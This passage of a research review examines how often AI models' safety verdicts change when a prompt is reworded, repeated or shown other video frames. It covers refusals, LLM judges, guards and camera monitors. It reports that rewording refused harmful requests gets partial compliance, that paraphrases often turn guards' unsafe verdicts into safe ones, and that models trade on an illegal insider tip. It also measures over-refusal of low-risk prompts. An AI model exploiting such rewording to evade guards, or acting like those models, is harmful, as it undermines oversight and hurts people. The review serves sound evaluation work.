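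Anonto and colleagues compare each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. For each pair, they calculate a confusion score from differences in the numbers that represent the prompts' tokens, the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens, and how improbable each prompt is as a whole. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose scores average at least 0.75.

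Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%. But the confusion rate was 40.9% for Mistral (about 204 of 499 refusals) and 0.4% for Qwen (about 2 of 500). Llama 2 13B refused far more often, 62.2% of the time, and had a confusion rate of 50.1%.

These figures do not mean that Mistral gives contradictory verdicts a hundred times as often as Qwen. The search always returns five accepted prompts, even if none of them is a paraphrase of the refused one. The score also rises as two prompts become less alike, so the clearest contradictions, nearly identical prompts with opposite verdicts, could score low. The share of clusters containing both a refusal and an acceptance would measure contradiction more directly. ParaGuard's labels are also somewhat uncertain because they depend on phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". The same kind of automatic scoring produced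 many false flips in Kadadekar's study of server load.

Anonto and colleagues also conclude that Mistral's refusals are most contradictory on low-risk prompts that closely resemble accepted ones, but the evidence is thin. The confusion rate was 59% in one low-risk group (about 19 of 32 refusals) and 28% in a high-risk group (about 5 of 18). Another low-risk group had a rate of 27% (3 of 11).

### Requests with harmless and harmful uses

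Rewording should matter most where a request is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, a malicious and an ambiguous version. The ambiguous version is a dual-use request, one that could serve either purpose, such as a question about diagnosing a security weakness. GPT-5.4 wrote four paraphrases of each, making five phrasings in all. The researchers sent them to 20 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

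On average, a model answered all five phrasings safely for 53.2% of the dual-use requests and all five unsafely for 21.4%. For the remaining 25.4%, it gave some safe answers and some unsafe ones. A safe answer could be a refusal, limited help, or an offer of a safer task.

The models also differed in how their answers changed when a request was reworded. Uppaal and colleagues scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 1, giving any unsafe answer a 0, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same request.

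| Model | Average gap, all answers | Average gap, safe answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Average of 20 models | 0.29 | 0.15 |

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, most of the gap disappears when only safe answers are counted, so the gap came mainly from answers switching between safe and unsafe. The two Claude models' safe answers also varied considerably in how helpful they were.

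The 25.4% figure can't be attributed to wording alone. The researchers ran the commercial models at their default temperatures and did not report how often verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated. A model that gives its usual verdict 95% of the time would flip at least once in five trials on 23% of unchanged prompts, so chance could account for nearly all of the flips in some models. This problem doesn't affect the smaller open models, which ran at temperature 0.

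The grading was also least accurate on dual-use requests. When people scored a sample of answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 3, the automatic score differed from their average by 0.78 points on dual-use requests and by about 0.2 on the others. People also disagreed more about dual-use answers, with each person's score differing from the others' average by 0.56 points. Human annotators checked that the three versions of each task matched, but they were not asked whether the paraphrases kept the same meaning.

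### Requests that a model has already refused

Rewording can change the verdict even when a request is clearly harmful. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took requests that the models had refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1, sent 25 variations of each, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%, but 27.7% of GPT-4o's requests and 31.8% of GPT-4.1's got at least partial compliance on one or more variations.

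The failures were concentrated on certain requests. If every variation had been equally likely to cause a failure, about 67% of the requests to GPT-4o and 74% of those to GPT-4.1 would have produced at least one, but most requests produced none. The content of a request predicted failure better than the style of the variation did, so an evaluator would learn more by testing many kinds of request than by testing a few requests in many styles.

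Some of the variations changed the scope of the request, so part of the compliance may have been justified. Heverin also started only with refused requests, so the test could detect changes from refusal to compliance but not the reverse.

### When a company's name changes the decision

Individual scenarios can be much more sensitive to rewording than these averages suggest. Scheurer and colleagues devised one in which an AI agent trading stocks for a struggling company must decide whether to use an illegal insider tip about a merger. A later experiment compared the original scenario with 36 variations in names, punctuation, formatting and wording, running each version 300 times on each of seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

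GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused to trade on the tip. The other four models, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B, often broke the law. Three of these four had a violation rate of 0% on one version and between 70% and 88% on another.

A few of the changes altered more than the wording. In a published example, the original describes a tip from "a reliable source" that a stock is certain to soar. In the rewrite, the tip comes from "a contact" and the stock is only likely to rise. These changes make the tip less tempting, but they don't make acting on it any more legal.

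Company names are a cleaner test because they should have no bearing on the decision. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 43% of runs when it worked for "Meridian Partners" and in 88% when it worked for "Phoenix Asset Management". The rates for two other names were 53% and 77%. With 300 runs per name, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the four rates, so the 45-point gap is a real effect.

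The change from 0% to 70–88% is still a comparison of extremes. It shows how far wording can move a result, but rewording a prompt once should usually have a smaller effect.

### Why the studies disagree

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found much steadier verdicts in May 2026. The study covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5 397B, each with its reasoning mode on and off (for Gemini, at a low and a minimal setting). Its 100 moral scenarios included ten pairs that described the same situation in different words. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs. Qwen matched on all ten in both modes, while Claude and DeepSeek matched on ten with reasoning off and nine with it on.

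Much of the apparent contrast with the other studies comes from the number of phrasings tested, since flip rates rise as phrasings are added. Madur used two for each scenario, Uppaal and colleagues used five, and Heverin used the original and 25 variations. If one of five answers differs from the rest, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and if the answers split two to three, six do. The 25.4% flip rate in OpenSafeIntent therefore means that two phrasings chosen at random would disagree between 10% and 15% of the time.

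| Test | Requests or scenarios | Phrasings of each | At least one flip | Two phrasings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, requests it had refused | 65 | 26 | 27.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1, requests it had refused | 66 | 26 | 31.8% | 5.3% |
| 20 models, dual-use requests | 115 | 5 | 25.4% | 10–15% |
| Five models, moral scenarios | 10 | 2 | 6% | 6% |

For the two GPT-4 models, the last column compares each variation with the original. The 6% for moral scenarios is six mismatches in 100 comparisons across all five models and both modes. Measured this way, the gap between the studies is much smaller.

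Ten pairs are also too few for a firm estimate. A model that gives different verdicts on a quarter of all such pairs would still give matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten about 24% of the time. Combining the five models doesn't solve this problem, because they all judged the same ten pairs. Madur puts the uncertainty for each model at about 20 percentage points either way. The study also used the majority of three answers to each version, which is steadier than the single answers used in most of the other tests.

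The type of rewording matters too, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in a much larger test of moral judgment. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B judge who was at fault in 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather in the story, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story in a neutral first-person style or in the third person changed 24.3%.

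van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits have no more effect than repetition, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of unchanged disputes. But that figure counts any disagreement among three runs, while the 7.5% compares one answer with the majority of three. A fair baseline would be perhaps half as large. For GPT-4.1 in particular, small edits altered 7.3% of verdicts, and even the generous baseline was only 3.9%. Small edits therefore probably have some effect, though a modest one.

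Retelling may have a larger effect partly because a neutral version removes clues about the narrator's attitude, and partly because the researchers adjusted the instructions to suit each format. In a separate test with 100 unchanged disputes, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%.

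Difficulty also affects how often verdicts change. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed far more often than verdicts that blamed the other party, and an edit was more likely to flip the verdict on disputes where a model's own verdicts were inconsistent. OpenSafeIntent's dual-use requests are ambiguous by design, so a higher flip rate is to be expected there.

Differences between models are harder to isolate. The insider-trading test gave all seven models the same wordings, and the GPT and Claude models were steady while the other four were not. That difference is real but covers only one scenario, and a model that always refuses there may be steady because the scenario is far from the point where it would start to comply. Some of these models' successors changed their verdicts on requests in OpenSafeIntent. Among the larger models in Lunardi and colleagues' tests of general knowledge, those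 with higher accuracy were also more consistent (correlation 0.79). This gives some reason to expect stronger models to be steadier, but the data on safety are too limited to confirm it.

### Rewording an LLM judge's instructions

The models used to judge safety are also sensitive to wording. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave 400 harmful requests to six models and collected one answer per model for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged these answers under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Six versions told it to assess each claim separately, and the rest told it to give an overall verdict. Half of the 12 versions described the judge as an expert.

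The measured share of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The answers never changed, so the judge must have reversed its verdict on about a quarter of them or more. Most of the effect came from surface wording, since DeepSeek's rate moved by up to 20.1 percentage points even among versions with the same structure and the same kind of role. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

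In each group, one of the three wordings produced stricter verdicts than the other two for almost every model. Rewording therefore largely shifts the judge's standard, and repeating the test with the same instructions would not average out the effect. Rewording had less effect on comparisons between models. DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all 12 versions, although models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed places in the ranking.

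Copyright caused most of the instability, as it did in Larsen's repeated-sampling study. The harmful rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests, by at most 5.4 points in every other category, and not at all for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the total, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six-model average moved. A benchmark without them would probably look much steadier. Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so we can't tell from this study which version of the instructions was the most accurate.

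### Judging the same answer in other words or languages

A judge may also change its verdict when someone rewords or translates the answer. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judges on GPT-4o mini's answers to 300 questions asking for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers translated every question and answer from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and also made ten rewrites of each answer to the first 300 questions.

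They reported both the percentage of verdicts that agreed and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows both figures for whether an answer was safe, with alpha in brackets.

| Judge | Advice, six languages | Violence and crime, six languages | Advice, rewritten in English |
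|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% (0.46) | 95% (0.80) | 78% (0.34) |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% (undefined) | 85% (0.50) | 99% (0.13) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% (0.58) | 94% (0.76) | 85% (0.65) |
| Command A | 99% (0.09) | 95% (0.37) | 98% (0.08) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% (0.51) | 97% (0.79) | 98% (0.49) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% (0.29) | 95% (0.75) | 98% (0.63) |

A model's verdicts can agree often even when its judgment is poor, if it gives nearly every answer the same verdict. GPT-4o mini's verdicts on rewritten advice agreed 99% of the time, but its alpha of 0.13 implies that it called more than 99% of the answers safe. Two of its verdicts picked at random would agree almost as often. It usually marked the few answers it called unsafe in one wording as safe in another, so its warnings carried little information.

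Gemini and Claude Haiku rated advice unsafe more often. Gemini gave different verdicts on 22% of pairs of rewrites, and Claude Haiku did so on 15%. In one case, Gemini rated the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

Not all of these differences are faults. The ten rewrites included a more enthusiastic endorsement and a more cautious one, and a judge could reasonably consider confident financial advice riskier than hedged advice. The translations came from Google Translate without a thorough human check. The judges also ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts might have changed without any rewriting. The results are therefore more useful for showing that judges are less reliable on advice than on violence than for measuring the effect of wording. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same contrast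 in agreement between judges. On the safety of English answers, alpha was 0.60 for violence and crime and −0.04 for advice.

Guards have a similar weakness, and it may be worse for unsafe content. Pinneri and Louizos tested six existing guards from Meta, IBM and Google on paraphrased answers. At least one paraphrase flipped the verdict for fewer than 1% of the answers a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard.

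The second range is uncertain because several of its rates are simple fractions, such as a half or three-fifths, which suggests that the guards rated few answers as confidently unsafe. A language model asked to rephrase a hostile sentence may also soften it, and a softer sentence can deserve a better score. Still, if even part of the difference is real, rewording is much more likely to get an unsafe answer past a guard than to block a safe one.

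## Do models that read images and video judge the same scene the same way twice?

A model that checks a camera feed for danger judges almost the same scene again and again. No published study appears to report how often its safety verdict flips from one frame to the next in cars or robots. The closest evidence comes from a November 2026 test of six recent models on dashcam videos. Converting a video to another format changed roughly 3% of verdicts from the two steadiest models and 23% from the least steady. In tests that asked small open models ordinary questions about videos, using slightly different frames from the same clip changed about one answer in five.

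### How a model judges a scene from a camera

To monitor a video, software sends still frames and a question to a vision-language model (VLM), and repeats this as new frames arrive. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, the model must either stay silent or give a warning, and its first warning must fall within a period that human annotators marked as risky. *HazardArena* (2026) uses a VLM as a guard for a robot. The robot performs an action unchanged if the VLM allows it, and performs a substitute action if the VLM refuses.

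Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, asked models for a decision every half second. Each time, the model received the last five seconds of video as 31 frames and had to decide whether to issue a warning now and rate the risk on a five-level scale. It had no record of its earlier answers. Successive inputs share 28 of their 31 frames, so they differ only slightly.

Small differences can still affect the answer. A moving camera changes the viewpoint, a bump in the road blurs the image, and a passing van can hide a pedestrian for a few frames. A model without memory can't infer that the pedestrian is still there if the van hides them in every frame it receives.

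The choice of frames can also affect a model's judgment. If software takes eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second clip, they are 1.25 seconds apart. A child who crosses a gap between parked cars in one second may appear in none of them, but shifting all eight frames by half a second could bring the child into view. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) uses this effect in a test that keeps the number of frames fixed but shifts them to capture either both of two events or neither. According to *PAS* (2025), models become more sensitive to such shifts when developers use low frame rates or merge frames.

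### Two verdicts on the same footage

Vasileva tested the models on 925 real clips, mostly of road accidents, and sent them 801 of the windows twice. The results include Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

The flip rate depends on both kappa and how often the model warns. If a model warns on a share q of windows, two independent answers would differ on 2q(1−q) of them. Multiplying that by 1 − kappa gives the share of windows on which the model's answers actually differ. For a model that warns on 30% of windows, that share is about 3% at a kappa of 0.93 and about 19% at a kappa of 0.54.

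Vasileva also edited 207 of the clips. One version changed only the video's format, resolution and frame rate. Another changed the colour of the vehicle or person involved in the accident, and a third erased that road user. A good monitor should give the same verdict on the first two versions and often a different one on the third. This resembles Weng and colleagues' pair of tests for written policies.

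Half a second before the accident, erasing the road user cut the share of clips with a warning by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The other two edits changed it by less than 6 points. These are net changes, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. We can estimate how many individual verdicts changed from the published confidence intervals. The width of an interval gives the variance per clip, which equals c − d², where c is the share of verdicts that changed and d is the change in the warning rate. For the erased road users, where Vasileva reports the actual share, the estimate is within about two points of it.

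| Model | Agreement between repeated answers (kappa) | Verdicts changed by conversion (estimate) | Verdicts changed by recolouring (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 3% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.87 | 13% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 3% | 8% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.68 | 16% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.54 | 17% | 21% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.51 | 23% | 18% |

The last column compares the recoloured clips with the converted ones. Much of the change in the less steady models probably has nothing to do with the edits. GLM warned on 79% of the recoloured clips. At that rate, its kappa of 0.54 implies that about 15% of its verdicts would differ if it judged the same clips twice.

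Flips between successive windows are harder to interpret, because the right verdict can change too. Three people judged some of the same windows. On clips with a hazard, they warned 25% of the time one second before the annotated start of the hazard, 56% half a second after it, and 84% half a second before the accident. A switch from silence to warning is therefore often correct. Vasileva's main results can't show whether a model's verdict flips back and forth within a clip, because they give only the share of clips with a warning at each moment.

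The human raters agreed with one another on 82% of decisions, so some windows are ambiguous, but models also got clear ones wrong. Nemotron gave no warning before the accident on 52% of hazard clips. Claude Opus 5.5 made the opposite error and warned on 57% of the clips that people rated a full second before the hazard began.

### Choosing slightly different frames

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, tested the effect of shifting which frames are sampled from a video while keeping their number and spacing the same. They gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about videos. Because the order of the options also affects answers, they asked each question with the options in ten different orders and took the most common answer.

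With eight frames per clip, shifting the frames changed 18.7% of answers for Qwen3-VL, 20.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, and about 15% for two InternVL models. Repeating the test with the same frames changed only 2.3% of answers for Qwen3-VL and 3.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy moved by less than two percentage points, since roughly as many answers became right as became wrong. Many of these answers were unstable even without the shift. When the researchers kept the frames fixed and compared one set of five option orders with another, the most common answers differed on about 19% of questions. Also shifting the frames raised this by 6 to 9 percentage points.

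Using more frames reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. As the number of frames rose from 4 to 32, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers that changed fell from 24.0% to 12.4% on one set of questions and from 34.7% to 22.1% on another. Vasileva took 31 frames from five seconds of video. These are much closer together than eight frames from a long clip, so a small shift should matter less.

Operators may cause such shifts without noticing. Zhu and colleagues compared four sampling methods in use, all of which count as uniform. Switching between any two changed the answers to between 12% and 24% of questions, although overall scores stayed within 1.2 points of each other. Changing video software could therefore change a monitor's judgments even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

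These were general questions, and safety verdicts may be more or less stable. One concern is that risk judgments seem to depend heavily on a few striking frames. In *RiskCueBench* (2026), which covers car crashes, protests, arson and ship collisions, playing the frames backwards or in random order reduced performance by only 1% to 3%. If one frame largely determines the verdict, the verdict could easily change when the software doesn't pick that frame.

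### Shuffling the answer options

Chang, Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of consistency in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (March 2026). They wrote about 2,700 questions about driving scenes, such as what colour the car on the far right is, and asked each one several times with its four possible answers in a different order.

They define two measures of sensitivity to the prompt. The first, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities that a model gives the options. The distance is 0.2 both when the probabilities go from 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% to 30%, 50%, 10% and 10%, and when they go from 90%, 10%, 0% and 0% to 70%, 30%, 0% and 0%, but only the first shift changes the top answer. The second measure, the flip rate, is the chance that a random shuffle changes the top answer. Unlike Larsen's flip rate, it does not rise with the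 number of trials.

Neither measure detects random guessing. A model that always gives each option a probability of 25% scores zero on both, because the shuffle doesn't change its probabilities. But two answers drawn from those probabilities agree only a quarter of the time.

Chang and colleagues compared two accuracy scores because they considered it impractical to compare full probability distributions. Single-trial accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right in one round. Multi-trial accuracy is the share it gets right in every round.

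| Model | Single-trial accuracy | Multi-trial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.9% | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| CogVLM 17B | 53.1% | 29.3% |

Chang and colleagues explain the drop in two conflicting ways, first as a shift in the probabilities and later as mostly random guessing. Guessing could explain most of GPT-4o's drop. If the model knew 68% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 76% in one round but just over 68% when an answer had to be right in all four rounds, because four lucky guesses are rare. Its multi-trial score was 66.1%. But a model that always picked the first option when unsure would get the same two scores, since shuffling puts the right answer first a quarter of the time. That model would be sensitive to the prompt, so we can't tell from the accuracy scores alone which explanation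 is right.

Zhu and colleagues' data support prompt sensitivity as the explanation, at least for the models they tested. They always used the model's most likely answer, so chance played no part in the choice. Yet 39% of the answers that were right with one order of options were wrong with at least one of the other nine orders.

The test shuffled the answer options but kept the image the same in every round, and its questions covered facts about the scene rather than safety judgments. The drop shows that many answers depend on the order of the options, but not how often they would change from one frame to the next.

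Chang and colleagues also tried to make the answers more reliable with self-supervised tuning, which needs no human labels. A model first describes a frame from a driving video. A copy of the model then receives only the preceding frames, covering five seconds, and learns to produce the same description. The weight given to a frame halves for each extra second it lies in the future. When answering, the tuned model also predicts the scene step by step, from the near future to the more distant future.

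The tuning narrowed the gap between single-trial and multi-trial accuracy for both models tested. For the first model, single-trial accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3% and multi-trial accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.0%. For the second, single-trial accuracy fell from 64.5% to 62.7% and multi-trial accuracy rose from 51.4% to 52.1%. About 70% of the narrowing therefore came from lower single-trial accuracy rather than from more answers that were right every time. The method did more for prediction, its main purpose. The first model's accuracy on questions about the scene 12 seconds ahead rose from 38.1% to 43.6%.

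### Steady answers that miss a change

Some models give consistent answers because they ignore what happens between frames. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues, October 2026) tested six open models on 200 simulated videos of a car driving forwards and 200 of a car reversing. All six answered "forward" every time, and a small set of real videos produced the same pattern. A monitor with this fault could give the same verdict whether a car was moving away from a child or backing towards one.

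Other answers depended more on the prompt than on the video. When asked whether a car was moving left or right, Qwen2-VL always answered "left". After the researchers added one labelled example of each direction to the prompt, it almost always answered "right", so it was correct on 92% of the videos of rightward motion but only 6% of those of leftward motion.

The models did hold information about direction. Sreeram and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations, and many of the classifiers could tell the motions apart. After brief fine-tuning, all six models told forwards from backwards perfectly on 80 new clips. The researchers did not test the models on single or shuffled frames, so the models may have learned to use visual clues other than motion.

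*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) found a similar gap with pairs of still images that differ only in a small edit that makes the scene unsafe. Three models judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, the model correctly answered a separate question about the edited region, so recognising the change was not enough to change the verdict.

In one study, checking whether a model's answer stayed the same when the video frames changed did little to find such errors. Ren and Chandra (2026), in *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models*, ranked answers by how much a user could trust them and measured how well the ranking put errors last. Adding the same model's answers to shifted, denser and reversed frames improved the ranking by less than 2%, while adding answers from two other models improved it by 14% and 18% on two sets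 of questions.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer. On questions where the video contradicted common expectations, three models gave the same answer 65% of the time, and 85% of these shared answers were wrong. Using sixteen frames instead of eight changed each model's accuracy on these questions by at most about one point.

### Does a longer window help?

A single frame can't show whether a car is speeding up, so more frames ought to improve a monitor's judgment. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) tested more than 25 older vision-language models with one to ten frames, spaced 0.1 to 1 second apart. The questions covered topics such as speed, direction and traffic lights. The best model averaged 57% accuracy, and the best person scored 65%.

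Going from one frame to three or four improved performance by about a third, but further frames added nothing. Accuracy was also higher with frames one second apart (59.2%) than with frames 0.2 seconds apart (50.7%). Brusnicki and colleagues explain that closely spaced frames are near-duplicates and carry little new information. But four frames span three seconds at the wider spacing and only 0.6 seconds at the narrower one, so we can't tell from this study whether the less similar frames or the longer time span made the difference.

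In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept the spacing at half a second and varied the length of the window. Their models had to infer a hidden hazard from an early sign, such as a car ahead braking for no visible reason. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the result for InternVL3.5-4B, then Qwen3-VL-8B, both after training on the task.

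| Window | Identifying the hazard | Avoiding false hazards | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 1.64 s |
| 2 seconds | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.16 / 0.26 | 1.49 / 2.35 s |
| 3 seconds | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 1.97 / 3.15 s |

The shortest window was best for identifying the hazard, and the two-second window was best for avoiding false hazards. With fewer than 80 test scenarios, the margin of error for identifying the hazard was about ±0.09, so the differences on that measure may be due to chance. Qwen's advantage in avoiding false hazards at two seconds is larger and more likely to be real.

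A longer video window also delays the answer. With three seconds of video, Qwen took 3.15 seconds to answer. In Liu and colleagues' videos, the median time from the first sign of danger to the collision or near-collision was about 2.9 seconds, so the answer would often come too late.

Neither study measured whether a longer window reduces flips. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that more frames would make answers less sensitive to sampling, but the extra frames would also slow the model down.

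### Similar scenes at the front door

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), an early study of safety judgments on real video, looked for uneven standards rather than changes in judgment between frames. It tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras, asking whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. In one case, GPT-4 said that a person checking papers by a door was not committing a crime but recommended calling the police because the person might be stealing mail.

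The models were fairly consistent when they judged the same video three times, with answers disagreeing in 0.8% of cases for GPT-4, 5.4% for Claude and 9.9% for Gemini. They applied their standards much less consistently across similar videos. When human annotators had found no crime, GPT-4 still recommended calling the police in 12% of its answers (excluding its many refusals), Gemini in 39% and Claude in 43%.

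Jain and colleagues use the term norm inconsistency for a model applying different norms in similar situations. Claude was 26 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police for a vehicle break-in than for a visitor waiting at the door, after adjusting for the time of day, the person's appearance and the neighbourhood. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the prompts did not mention the neighbourhood.

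The recorded features explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in each model's recommendations. Jain and colleagues regard the rest as arbitrary, but some of it may be justified. Two videos labeled "waits at the entrance" can differ in what the person carries or does, and a careful human judge might also consider those details.

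## Why do verdicts flip?

Flips are concentrated in a minority of cases. Larsen's models gave about three-quarters of requests the same label all 20 times, and most of the requests in Heverin's test were refused in every variation. The unstable cases may lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small disturbance can change the verdict. This would explain much of the evidence, but some flips probably occur because the rule can reasonably be read in more than one way. Some verdicts would still be wrong even if none flipped.

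### A noisy threshold

Suppose a system gives each case a risk score and blocks the case if the score is above a threshold. Random noise, perhaps from token sampling, processor rounding or a slightly different camera frame, raises or lowers the score each time. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the system gives its more common verdict with probability p = Φ(m), where m is the margin (the distance between the noise-free score and the threshold) divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(m) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point m standard deviations above its mean. Two independent judgments of the same case disagree with probability 2p(1−p), as before.

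| Margin, in standard deviations of noise | Chance of the commoner verdict | Two judgments disagree | A flip within 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | over 99% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% | 97% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 3% |

If a case is one standard deviation of noise from the boundary, halving the noise puts it two standard deviations away and cuts disagreement between repeated verdicts from 27% to 4%. A case exactly on the boundary still flips half the time, however small the noise.

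If scores are spread evenly around the threshold, about 73% of disagreements come from cases within one standard deviation of it, and 97% from cases within two. Moving the threshold then changes which cases flip but not how many. An operator who makes a guard stricter to get more consistent verdicts on one group of borderline cases will get less consistent verdicts on another.

### Boundary crossings in diffusion language models

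*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partially tests this idea in diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. At each step, a simple monitor used the model's internal state to score whether the user's prompt was harmful. The correct verdict stayed the same because the prompt never changed, so every time the score crossed the boundary between harmful and harmless counted as a flip.

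In all four models tested, the score was most likely to cross the boundary at the next step when it was already near it. The chance of crossing fell sharply with distance and was close to zero beyond a small margin. This fits the noisy-threshold model but is a weak test of it, because any score that moves in small steps will cross a boundary more often when it starts nearby, whatever the shape of the noise.

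The number of near-boundary steps in a prompt predicted the monitor's mistakes. On one model, the monitor's F1 score, which gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, was about 90% on prompts with no such steps and between 55% and 77% on the prompts with the most. Uncertainty in the language model's choice of words predicted mistakes less well. A case's closeness to the particular monitor's boundary therefore seems to matter most, so a case that is easy for one monitor may be borderline for another.

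Unstable cases were also more likely to be attacks, meaning prompts written to evade safety systems. Attacks made up 38% to 46% of the prompts with no near-boundary steps, but 67% to 89% of the prompts with the most. Nearly half of the test prompts were attacks, far more than in ordinary traffic, so these percentages would not apply to a public service. The pattern still gives operators a reason to treat an unstable verdict as a possible sign of an attack.

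### What the model leaves out

Liu and colleagues found that once a score came near the boundary, it tended to stay there for several steps. This conflicts with the simplest version of the model, which assumes that the noise in each judgment is independent.

Shared noise makes verdicts look steadier than they are. If a case lies exactly on the boundary, two judgments with independent noise disagree 50% of the time. They disagree 33% of the time if the noise in the two judgments has a correlation of 0.5, and 14% of the time if the correlation is 0.9. The verdict depends just as much on chance, but repeating the judgment reveals less of that dependence. The date in the prompt is one source of shared noise, so someone who ran every trial on one day would have missed the changes that Zahran and colleagues found between dates.

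The model also leaves out cues that push the score in a consistent direction. In the insider-trading experiment, changing the company name raised Llama 3.3 70B's lawbreaking rate from 43% to 88%, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.35 standard deviations in the score. Repeating the test under either name would only measure the rate for that name more precisely.

A change in the refusal rate can mean that the scores moved or that the threshold did. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory. The theory treats the scores of safe and unsafe requests as two overlapping bell curves. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones, and let z be the inverse of Φ, which converts a share into standard deviations. Then:

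- Discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A higher value means that the model is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower value means that the model refuses more readily.

The standard deviation here is the spread of scores across different requests, so d′ does not show how often a verdict changes on repetition.

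Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly. They wrote each prompt in a vague version, an explicit version, and a third version that added instructions for what to do when uncertain. Clearer prompts mostly made the models readier to refuse, as the average criterion (lower means readier to refuse) fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with the most explicit. The average d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe from safe requests, rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that may be due to chance. A model with these values would refuse 75% of unsafe and 4.6% of safe requests under the vague prompts, and 80% and 5.8% under the most explicit ones.

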